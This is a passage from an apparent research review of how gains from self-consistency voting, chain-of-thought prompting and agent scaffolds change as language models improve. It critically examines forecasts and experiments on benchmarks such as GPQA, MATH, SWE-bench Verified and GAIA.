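When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is the most common. Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. The average gain on a benchmark therefore depends on how many questions have the right answer as the most common one. As a model improves, voting on a given question first lowers accuracy, then raises it, and eventually makes no difference.

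*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) finds this pattern in real models. Voting helped on easy questions but made no difference or did harm on hard ones. Agreement was also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Even in the fifth of cases with the most agreement, the consensus answer was correct only 42% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark.

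*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small Qwen and Llama models on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, and voting backfired on 56.6% of them for one family and 65.7% for the other. The paper preregistered the effect and confirmed it on 151 held-out questions. The Llama result is weaker evidence because that model started near chance. The overall score does not necessarily fall, since large gains on a few questions can outweigh small losses on many.

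Choosing the best number of samples for each question, from 1 to 64, would raise accuracy by 14 to 17 points over a single sample. But this requires knowing the right answers, and the gain shrinks under cross-validation. The researchers tried choosing the number based on how much the answers agreed and how uncertain the model seemed. Neither signal changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points compared with always taking 64 samples.

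The table above assumes independent attempts, but a model often repeats its mistakes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes how the benefit of extra samples disappears as errors become perfectly correlated, because the samples then all fail together. It also cites a finding by Costello and colleagues that voting adds less as self-training raises a model's single-attempt accuracy. The fitted curves for self-consistency have no term for correlated errors, so they would not reflect a change in how varied a model's mistakes are.

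### Telling the explanations apart

The gain from chain-of-thought prompting may shrink because scores are already near the benchmark's maximum, because the model reasons without the prompt, or because training on similar problems has changed the baseline score. Each explanation needs a different check.

We can check for a ceiling effect by calculating the share of remaining errors that the technique removes. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares Qwen3-32B with and without thinking on 2,417 examples. Thinking raised the main score by only 0.7 points, from 98.5% to 99.2%, but this removed nearly half of the remaining shortfall. The paper leaves thinking off in its main experiments because the improvement did not justify the extra computation. That choice is sensible for this test, but a harder test might well show a much larger gain.

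If a model's baseline answers already contain reasoning, suppressing that reasoning should restore the gain from chain of thought. On maths, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a large gain over answers without a chain of thought. This makes reasoning in the baseline the most convincing explanation for small gains from a chain-of-thought prompt on maths, at least for models of that kind. It cannot explain every small gain, because on MMLU the same model gained only 4.6 points over a baseline without written reasoning, although it still had 26 points of room to improve.

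The benefit of chain-of-thought prompting probably depends more on the task than on the model. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues of more than 100 papers, which found that chain-of-thought prompting helps most on problems with symbolic or multi-step structure. In several other settings, direct answers did about as well. A researcher who moved from GSM8K to a knowledge test as models improved could mistake this difference between tasks for a decline in the benefit over time.

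Training on similar problems is harder to isolate. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call it "training on the test task" when models are prepared for the kind of problem a benchmark contains. This differs from contamination, in which the actual test questions leak into the training data. According to Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, the earlier work showed that such training can make performance look more predictable while confounding comparisons over time.

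Such practice could shrink or enlarge a technique's gain. The gain would shrink if a model practised giving bare answers, which would raise its direct score, and grow if it practised writing out solutions, which would raise its chain-of-thought score. The Qwen model scored 17% on MATH with direct prompting and 84% with chain of thought, which suggests that whatever maths practice it had helped almost entirely through written steps. But if newer base models did beat the 2024 forecasts for direct prompting, some practice may have helped them answer without written steps.

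Zhang and colleagues did test for contamination. They compared each model's score on MATH-500, an older set of competition problems, with its score on the AIME 2025 competition:

log-odds(AIME) = α + β × log-odds(MATH-500) + γ × (1 if the model came out after AIME 2025, otherwise 0)

If leaked AIME questions had inflated the newer models' scores, γ would be positive. The estimate was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15, 90 models). *Prescriptive Scaling of LM Capabilities*, an independent rerun on the released data, puts γ at 0.58. An effect of that size would raise a model's expected score from 50% to 64%, so the test is too imprecise to rule out substantial inflation. It also cannot detect the effect of general practice on competition maths, which would raise both scores.

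A stronger test would give older and newer models the same extra training on practice problems and then measure the gain on freshly written ones. If the difference between generations disappeared, training on the task probably caused it.

### Attainable scores over time

Zhang and colleagues' main question was how long a fitted curve stays accurate as training methods improve. They looked at models after post-training and asked what score the best of them reach for a given amount of pretraining compute. Because one freak result can set a record, they estimated the level that 98% of models should fall below. They call this level a capability boundary and fit it with an S-shaped curve:

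boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + b log₁₀ C)

Here C is the base model's pretraining compute, y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the rise, and a and b set its position and steepness. The researchers require b to be zero or more, so the boundary never falls as compute increases.

They divided models from the Open LLM Leaderboard into four periods running up to March 2025. They fitted the curve to each of the first three periods and checked it on the next, using only the range of compute that both periods covered, so this tested extrapolation in time but not in compute.

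On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and MuSR, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The boundary for the hardest MATH problems kept moving up, so too many newer models exceeded the earlier boundary, especially in the earliest comparison. The boundary for IFEval, the instruction-following test, also moved up, but by less. The independent rerun produced the same division between tasks.

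"Within 2 points" is a less demanding standard than it sounds. The target was for 98% of models to fall below the boundary, so a boundary set far too high, with every model below it, would miss by only 2 points. A 2-point miss in the other direction would mean that 4% of models beat the boundary, twice as many as intended. The researchers therefore used a second measure, which also accounts for how far scores lie from the boundary, and it was stable on the same four tasks. Averaged over all six tasks, the S-shaped curve missed its target by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

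Zhang and colleagues ran about 2,400 more models released between April 2024 and March 2026, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The earlier boundaries still held on most tasks. The main exceptions were again on MATH, where the improvement came mostly from models with a lot of pretraining compute.

To separate size from time, they fitted another model with both as inputs. Its estimates of the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters are:

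| Benchmark | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

A maths forecast based on the early models would therefore have been useless for the later ones, even for models of the same size. The later models also improved on MMLU-Pro, but larger models kept a clear advantage.

All of these forecasts are of scores. The leaderboard has one score per model and benchmark, measured under a fixed procedure, so it has no pairs of scores with and without a technique. Fitting a separate boundary to each condition would not solve this, because different models could set the two boundaries, and the distance between them might not equal any single model's gain. Zhang and colleagues' results do suggest that old forecasts of a gain are most likely to fail on competition maths, where the attainable score moved most and where the 2026 measurements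 found some of the largest gains from written reasoning.

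## How fits on benchmark scores fared on later agents

A model with no scaffold cannot open a file or run a test, so its score on most agent tasks would be zero or meaningless. For agents, the gain from a scaffold therefore usually means the difference in score between a simple scaffold and a better one.

### AgentBench and AgentBoard

In 2024 Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of varied agent tasks. They took the agent scores from the benchmarks' leaderboards and predicted them from capability scores, which they recalculated for instruction-tuned models using seven ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed the training compute of GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the researchers could not use compute to choose which models to hold out. Instead, they held out the top 10% by agent score. These were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and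 only GPT-4 on AgentBoard.

The curves predicted the held-out scores accurately, even though the models in the fit scored more than ten points lower than the held-out models. But with only one or two held-out models per benchmark, a close prediction could be luck. In a harder test on AgentBench, the researchers fitted the curve to 80% of the models and predicted the other 20%. The curve followed the general trend but underestimated the strong models.

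Coding skill carried much of the weight. With scores running from 0 to 1, the AgentBench equation is

log-odds ≈ 2.63 × HumanEval + 2.34 × MMLU + 0.82 × ARC-C + smaller terms − 6.37

GPT-4 scores 87% on HumanEval and the chat version of Llama-2 70B scores 32%. That difference adds 1.46 to GPT-4's predicted log-odds, while its lead on MMLU adds only 0.54. On AgentBoard, the weight on HumanEval is even higher, at 3.36, and the weight on MMLU is slightly negative. Like the weights for maths, these weights are only weak evidence that coding skill makes a model a better agent.

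These fits predict an agent's score, but not how much a scaffold improves it. Each model has one score per benchmark, obtained with the scaffold that the benchmark supplies. If a better scaffold had doubled GPT-4's score, the fit could not have predicted the increase.

### A forecast from release dates

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six ways to forecast the frontier of agent performance, meaning the best performance available at a given time. The future agents would be built on models that did not exist yet, so there were no benchmark scores to put into Ruan and colleagues' equations.

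Each method starts from either a model's training compute or its release date. Two fit an S-shaped curve directly from that input to the benchmark score. The other four first predict an intermediate measure of capability, either the first principal component of several benchmark scores or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

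To test the methods, the researchers took 38 models with scores on the six benchmarks of the second Open LLM Leaderboard and sorted them by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the frontier models in the second, then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors in percentage points:

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
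|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The researchers chose the second-best method, from release date through Elo, because nearly every frontier model has a public release date and an Elo rating. Many have no published compute figure or full set of benchmark scores. The method has two steps:

Elo = c × (release date) + d

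score = σ(e × Elo + f)

They fit the first equation to frontier models only and the second to all models, assuming that benchmark scores depend on capability in the same way for frontier models as for others.

The backtest was easier than the forecast because some of its test periods lasted only two months and its benchmarks contained no agent tasks. The forecast predicted agent performance almost a year ahead. Elo ratings also correspond only loosely to agent performance. GPT-4o mini had a slightly higher rating than the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1274 against 1268), but in the researchers' own scaffold it solved 8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with Claude's 27%.

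That scaffold gave the model a Bash shell, a Python shell and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. Pimpale and colleagues used it to run 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. For RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research engineering, they used eight models' results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches the expert baseline.

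The "low-elicitation" forecast used only the simple-scaffold results. The "high-elicitation" forecast also used the best results from public leaderboards, where developers had used more elaborate scaffolds, benchmark-specific prompts and repeated attempts.

| Benchmark | Best simple-scaffold score in the data | Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast for January 2026 |
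|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 34% | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 20% | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.51 | 0.73 | None |

The difference between the two forecasts, 33 points on SWE-bench Verified and 11 on Cybench, is in effect a forecast of the gain from better elicitation. Pimpale and colleagues attribute the smaller difference on Cybench to the lack of effort people had put into that benchmark so far. The difference therefore depends on how hard people have worked on a benchmark as well as on the models.

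The forecast gap of 33 points was close to the 29-point gap already observed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the paper's scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. But the better scaffold multiplied Claude's odds of solving a task by 3.3, while the forecast implied a factor of 5.7 by January 2026. Measured in odds, the two curves therefore implied that good scaffolding would matter more as models improved.

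### SWE-bench Verified in January 2026

The opposite happened. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent scaffolds, gives results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. In the table below, the simple scaffold is mini-SWE-agent and the strong one is Anthropic's own.

| | Forecast for January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Error of the forecast |
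|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 54% | 76.8% | 22.8 points too low |
| Strong scaffold | 87% | 80.9% | 6.1 points too high |
| Gap | 33 points | 4.1 points | 28.9 points too large |

The strong-scaffold forecast was fairly accurate, with an error smaller than the 9.5 points typical of the backtest. The simple-scaffold forecast was poor. Their errors went in opposite directions, so the predicted gap between the scaffolds was about eight times too large. Opus 4.5 scored 77.6% with OpenHands, an elaborate open-source scaffold, less than a point above its score with mini-SWE-agent.

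The gap shrank in odds as well as in points, so the shrinkage does not merely reflect the ceiling on scores. The odds of success with Anthropic's scaffold were about 1.3 times those with mini-SWE-agent, compared with a forecast of 5.7 times.

The comparison is valid only if mini-SWE-agent resembles the scaffold behind the forecast. Mini-SWE-agent has simpler tools. The official SWE-bench site describes it as a plain loop in which the model has only a Bash shell, and the site's developers use it to compare models on equal terms. Pimpale and colleagues also gave their agent some advice specific to the benchmark, telling it to find the faulty file, fix the bug and write a new test.

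In other respects mini-SWE-agent may be more favorable to models. The 50-message limit could have stopped some of Pimpale and colleagues' agents early, and the 76.8% comes from a run with extended thinking. At medium reasoning effort, Opus 4.5 scored 74.4%. None of the models that Guo and colleagues list under mini-SWE-agent is among the 17 that Pimpale and colleagues tested, so these results can't be used to calibrate the two scaffolds directly. One result suggests that the scaffolds differ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in the same month as the forecast, scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent, almost the level that the low-elicitation curve reached only in January 2026. Either that model was a big advance on its predecessor or mini-SWE-agent gets higher scores from the same model.

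But the low-elicitation forecast would be entirely right only if Opus 4.5 scored more than 20 points lower with the older scaffold than with one that has fewer tools, which seems unlikely. The narrowing also appears without Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold. The gap between mini-SWE-agent and Anthropic's own scaffold fell from 11 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4 for Opus 4.5.

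Guo and colleagues warn that their table combines results from many sources, with different reasoning settings and numbers of retries. Other collections put Opus 4.5 in the same range. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a compilation of published results, lists 77.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 79.0% in OpenHands. The gap between scaffolds was larger for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, which scored 68.4% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.0% in the fuller SWE-agent scaffold. Even that gap of nearly 8 points is less than a quarter of the forecast gap.

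Some of the runs took place after January, since the benchmark's developers re-ran current models in mini-SWE-agent in February 2026 (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). This does not affect the comparison, because the forecast depends on a model's release date, not its test date.

The low-elicitation curve later underestimated scores by even more. It predicted a score of 90% in January 2028, but by 1 September 2026 three models had passed 96% using mini-SWE-agent, led by Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The high-elicitation curve predicted 90% in March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, which contains the actual outcome.

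Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for the new reasoning systems and might be too conservative. Reasoning is probably not the whole explanation, because OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning system in their data, solved 34% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold, only one point more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another likely cause is that developers began training models to work as agents. Guo and colleagues describe how planning, tool use and recovery from errors have moved from the scaffold into the model. A model that already searches the repository and runs the tests on its own gains little from a scaffold that makes it do so.

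### Faulty tests and leaked problems

Flaws in SWE-bench Verified could also have narrowed the gap. The benchmark consists of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, and a solution counts if it passes hidden tests. According to SWE-bench, human annotators had checked that each problem was clear and its tests correct. But OpenAI concluded in a February 2026 analysis that the benchmark had lost its value, after finding that models had seen some of the problems during training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

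Leaked problems raise scores in any scaffold, but they probably help most in a simple one, because a model that has memorized the fix does not need help finding the bug. Some of the 23-point error in the low-elicitation forecast may therefore come from memorization rather than skill, and a good scaffold may add more than 4 points on unfamiliar bugs.

Faulty tests limit how high an agent can honestly score. If that limit had been around 81%, a strong scaffold could barely have improved on 76.8%. The later scores of 96% and 97% are evidence against a limit that low, unless the newer models had learned the particular details that the faulty tests require. The benchmark's developers have also repaired some tasks over time, so scores from different dates may come from slightly different versions of the benchmark.

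SWE-rebench, which collects newer bug reports, gives a rough idea of how much the SWE-bench Verified scores might be inflated. Gemini 3 Pro solved 74.2% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, but its preview version solved 56.5% of SWE-rebench. Leaked problems could explain the 18-point difference, but so could harder tasks on SWE-rebench.

Developers have not always run all 500 tasks either. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 that do not run reliably on the organisation's systems, and OpenAI reported GPT-5's result on 477. A score of 75% on 477 tasks could be between 72% and 76% on the full set, depending on how the model would have done on the other 23. That range is as wide as the gap between Opus 4.5's scores with mini-SWE-agent and with Anthropic's scaffold. Anthropic used all 500 tasks for its later releases.

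These flaws make the exact gap uncertain, but it could hardly be as large as 33 points, because Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, which left only about 23 points to gain.

### When several agents do worse than one

Pimpale and colleagues forecast two scores and left the gain to subtraction. A study from Google and MIT looked for an equation that shows when a more elaborate scaffold helps. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, all running on the same model:

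- **Independent:** several agents work alone, and the software joins their answers without checking them.
- **Centralized:** one agent hands out the work and checks the results.
- **Decentralized:** the agents debate until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** a central agent hands out the work, but the others can also talk to each other.

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The April 2026 revision added SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, each tested with eight models, which brought the total to 260 configurations. All configurations used the same prompts and tools and had about the same total budget, so each agent in a team had a smaller budget than an agent working alone.

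These are the average scores for a single agent and for the best kind of team on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +2.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command line | 34.4% | 35.0% | +0.6 |
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% | −1.1 |
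| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −22.2 |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +3.5 |

The two large effects are consistent with how the tasks are structured. Three agents can study a company's filings, news and operations at the same time, but crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams used up their budget discussing those steps.

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression with 20 constants to all 260 results. In abbreviated form it is

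success rate = 0.430 + 0.126 I + 0.166 T + 0.250 B + 0.040 A − 0.236 (B × A) + …

I is the model's score on a published capability index, T depends on the number of tools, B is the single agent's score, and A depends on the number of agents. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average. The remaining terms describe how a team works, such as how many extra turns it takes and how much work its members duplicate. The researchers measured these features once per kind of team and used the same values on every benchmark.

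If we ignore the remaining terms, adding agents changes the success rate in proportion to 0.040 − 0.236 B. The effect is positive when a single agent does badly and turns negative once B exceeds 0.040/0.236, or 0.17. Kim and colleagues convert this to a single-agent score of about 45% and conclude that coordination stops helping above that level.

The threshold is 0.17 standard deviations above the average single-agent score, which was about 46%, but this estimate is imprecise. It depends on the constant of 0.040, which has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Across that interval, the threshold moves from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

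The evidence for falling returns is weaker than the paper's conclusion implies. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark are not independent. The p-value of the B × A term rose from 0.004 to 0.105 when the researchers allowed for this, and to 0.084 when they instead corrected for testing many terms at once. They still call falling returns their most robust finding, because the term for B alone passes both checks. But falling returns depend on the B × A term, which passes neither. The term for B alone is positive, which means only that teams do better where a single agent does better.

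Kim and colleagues also report that the 45% rule held in 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Their published scores reproduce this figure (15 of 16) if we compare the single agent with the best of the four teams. This comparison favours the rule below the threshold, because the best of four noisy scores will often beat one score by chance. They ran only 20 tasks per benchmark, so each task counts for 5 points, and three of the gains below the threshold amount to a single task.

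On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano solved 5% of the tasks alone and 25% to 35% in teams, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75% alone and 55% to 70% in teams. A ceiling can shrink a gain to zero but cannot make it negative, so teamwork may have lowered the stronger model's score. But some of the contrast is probably due to chance, because if a single agent is unlucky on 20 tasks, its score is too low and the apparent gain from a team is too high by the same amount.

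### Choosing a team and predicting its score

The full equation has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, meaning that its squared errors on held-out configurations were 37% smaller than those from always guessing the average. Its typical error was only about 21% smaller. A version with just the capability index, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360 with 4 constants, so the other 16 constants added almost nothing. The full equation also has the highest AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra constants, of the four versions the researchers compared. They cite AIC in favour of the full equation, but lower values are better.

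The choice of capability measure made a larger difference. When Kim and colleagues replaced the index with each model's average single-agent score on their own six benchmarks, R² rose to 0.413. The two measures correlated at only 0.45, so the general index, which rests mostly on question-and-answer tests, predicted how well a model works as an agent only moderately well. But part of the improvement is circular, because the single-agent scores are also among the results the equation predicts.

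The equation was much better at choosing between architectures. It picked the best of the five in 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a rule based on capability alone and 20% for random choice. But the equation had already been fitted to other models' scores on the same tasks. A simple rule such as "use whatever worked best for other models on this benchmark" might have done nearly as well, and the paper does not report a comparison with one. When the equation was fitted to five benchmarks and used to predict scores on the sixth, it did poorly.

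The revision shows how much the findings depend on the choice of tasks. On the original four benchmarks, teams' extra turns seemed to do more damage when there were many tools (a coefficient of −0.162, p < 0.001). With all six benchmarks, the coefficient shrank to −0.033 and was no longer significant.

### The equation on newer models

Kim and colleagues also tested the equation on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using the web research tasks of BrowseComp-Plus. All three models score 75 on the capability index, slightly above the range of 42 to 71 used in the fit, so the equation makes the same predictions for each. Its average error was 6.1 points for teams and 13.8 for single agents, whose scores it consistently overestimated.

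The paper presents the result for teams as reasonably well calibrated. Subtracting the single-agent scores gives a different picture of the gains:

| | Predicted for all three | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent score | 52.1% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Gain, centralized | −4.1 | +3 | +8 | +14 |
| Gain, decentralized | −2.5 | +3 | +14 | +6 |
| Gain, independent | −10.8 | −10 | +4 | +2 |
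| Gain, hybrid | +3.9 | −6 | +8 | +6 |

The predicted gain had the right sign in only 3 of the 12 cases, and its average error was 9.4 points. For centralized teams, the predicted scores were off by only 0, 4 and 0 points, but the predicted gains were off by 7 to 18 points because the single-agent predictions were so inaccurate.

The equation also predicted that the hybrid team would be best for every model, but that team was not the best for any of them. The centralized team did best with Gemini 3 Flash, the decentralized team did best with Gemini 3 Pro, and the two tied for best with GPT-5.2. Three models on one benchmark are a small sample, but zero correct predictions out of three is far below the 87% success rate on familiar configurations.

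## Experiments that run the same scaffolds on many models

The most direct way to learn how a scaffold's gain changes with capability is to run the same scaffolds on a series of models and compare the scores. Researchers published three such experiments in 2026, and the results appear to conflict. In one, a richer scaffold helped stronger models less on bug fixing but more on larger software projects. In another, the most capable Claude model gained the most. In the third, the gain either fell as capability rose or showed no clear trend, depending on which scaffolds the researchers compared.

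### Bug fixing and larger projects

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent, the plain Bash loop, with OpenCode, a full coding product that has its own tools for handling files and managing the model's context. They ran both on five Qwen and five DeepSeek models, ranked within each family by a published coding index. For bug fixing, they used a random sample of 300 of the 731 issues in SWE-bench Pro, which come from real software projects.

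On the Qwen models, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 6.00 points with the weakest, Qwen3-Max, to 2.67 with the strongest, Qwen3.7-Max. On the DeepSeek models, the lead was small with R1, grew with V3 and V3.1, and nearly disappeared with V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent.

Hu and colleagues suggest that very weak models cannot use a complex scaffold and that strong ones hardly need it. But R1 is an awkward starting point for the DeepSeek series because it is a reasoning model. The researchers ran every model in non-thinking mode, yet in mini-SWE-agent R1 still wrote about 31,000 tokens per task, compared with 1,900 for V3 in a similar number of steps. R1 probably reasoned at length anyway, so its small gain may have more to do with being a reasoning model than with being weak.

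The pattern changed on larger tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent is given a finished program and must write an equivalent one from scratch. In GitTaskBench, it must work out how to use an existing code repository for some open-ended purpose. On a sample of 70 ProgramBench tasks, only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. On the 54 GitTaskBench tasks, OpenCode began to help at Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1. These thresholds are rough, since a single GitTaskBench task changes the score by almost 2 points.

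The results for the strongest models are more reliable because the researchers ran them on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. On SWE-bench Pro, the same two models had gained only 2.7 and 0.6 points. V4-Pro solved only about a third of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, so a ceiling cannot explain its small gain. Hu and colleagues think developers may have trained recent models on similar bug-fixing tasks, which would make them less dependent on a scaffold.

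The step limit may have widened the ProgramBench gap. To save money, the researchers allowed 300 steps per task instead of the benchmark's usual 1,000. OpenCode lets a model make several tool calls in one step. On SWE-bench Pro, the stronger Qwen models did this more, with calls per step increasing from 1.1 for Qwen3-Max to 1.9 for Qwen3.7-Max. A tight limit would therefore hurt mini-SWE-agent more than OpenCode, at least on the longest runs.

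### Eighteen tasks and eight tasks

With 300 tasks, the Qwen leads of 6.00 and 2.67 points amount to 18 tasks and 8 tasks. Only tasks that one scaffold solves and the other fails contribute to a lead. If the scaffolds disagree on a share q of n tasks, and the gain is g, then

standard error of the gain = √[(q − g²) / n]

Hu and colleagues do not report q. If it was 20%, or 60 tasks, for both models, then OpenCode solved 39 of the disputed tasks and mini-SWE-agent 21 with Qwen3-Max, and the split was 34 to 26 with Qwen3.7-Max. Each lead would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. If the two errors are independent, the 3.3-point drop in OpenCode's lead has a standard error of 3.6 points and a 95% interval from a 10.4-point drop to a 3.8-point rise, so the drop could easily be noise.

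An assumption of 20% is reasonable, because two runs of the same scaffold can disagree that often. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, repeating each setup ten times. Scores for the same setup had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points, and they still varied when the temperature was set to 0, as Hu and colleagues had done. The median standard deviation, 1.5 points, implies that two runs disagree on about 22% of tasks.

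Older results in *SWE-agent* (2024) imply a lower rate of disagreement between runs. Across six runs, GPT-4 solved 17.9% of tasks on one attempt and 23.9% within two, so a pair of runs disagreed on about 12% of tasks. Even at that rate, the fall in OpenCode's lead would have a standard error of 2.8 points. If, with both Qwen models, OpenCode had solved every task that mini-SWE-agent solved, the fall would be barely significant at the 5% level.

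Some other evidence suggests that the narrowing is real. Hu and colleagues describe it as gradual across all five Qwen models, which is more convincing than a difference between two end points. They also collected leaderboard results for SWE-bench Verified, where the OpenHands scaffold's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with Claude Sonnet 4. That fall is about three standard errors, given 500 tasks and the same assumption about disagreements. However, these results, like the scores in Guo and colleagues' table, may come from runs with different settings.

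### A preregistered prediction about better models

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a preregistered prediction that better models depend less on their scaffolds. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each.

The simplest scaffold was ReAct, a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model writes a plan, carries it out with tools, then checks the answer and sends it back if necessary. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

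Starace registered four hypotheses:

- Changing the scaffold would move at least one model's Level 1 score by 10 points or more.
- The three flagship models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) would be less sensitive to the scaffold than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.
- The multi-role scaffold would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1.
- Planning first would help on questions that come with files.

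The table gives Level 2 accuracy in per cent. The spread is the best scaffold's score minus the worst's, in points.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Spread, Level 2 | Spread, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 2.9 |
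| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

Haiku's results alone confirmed the first hypothesis. The third hypothesis held for the Claude models, except for an advantage for Sonnet at Level 1. Gemini and GPT-5.5 showed no clear benefit from the multi-role scaffold at either level. The fourth hypothesis failed, though only 16 questions came with document files.

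The second hypothesis is the one relevant to scaling. Within the Claude family, the Level 1 spread shrinks as predicted, from 25 points to 13 to 3, but the Level 2 spread does not. Opus, the most capable of the three models, gained 28 points from Planner-Actor-Rater over ReAct, compared with 22 for Sonnet and 19 for Haiku. Starace concludes that scaffold effects differ between models, but not in the predicted direction.

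That conclusion depends heavily on Opus, without which the results would have supported the prediction. The registered hypothesis compared flagship models with the others, and at Level 2 the average spread is about 17 points for the three flagships and 24 for Sonnet and Haiku. Sonnet also gained as much as Opus from Planner-Actor-Rater when the gains are measured in log-odds across both levels.

The size of Opus's gain is also uncertain. The table leaves out 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two structured scaffolds, that ended because of a fault in fetching web pages. Starace links the fault to runs in which the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from the model's context. These were probably long runs on hard questions, so leaving them out probably overstates the structured scaffolds' scores. Counting them as wrong answers reduces the gains over ReAct to 14 points for Opus,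 10 for Sonnet and 11 for Haiku. Opus still gains the most, but its lead could be due to chance.

A more serious problem is that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct kept its standard web browser, while the two structured scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Opus's scores in the structured scaffolds were within 1.3 points of each other, and its ReAct score was about 27 points lower. Opus's gain over ReAct may come more from the search tool than from planning or checking.

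Starace recommends comparing Planner-Actor-Rater with planner-then-executor to judge structure, because the two had the same tools. At Level 2, Planner-Actor-Rater led by 26.2 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, but trailed by 10.9 for Gemini and 4.3 for GPT-5.5. This looks much more like the original prediction, although most of the trend comes from Haiku, which did badly when it had to follow a fixed plan.

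Starace had also planned to turn reasoning on, but switched it off for every model to control costs. The results may not carry over to the same models with reasoning on, because reasoning already lets them plan and check their work before answering.

### Five scaffolds on very small models

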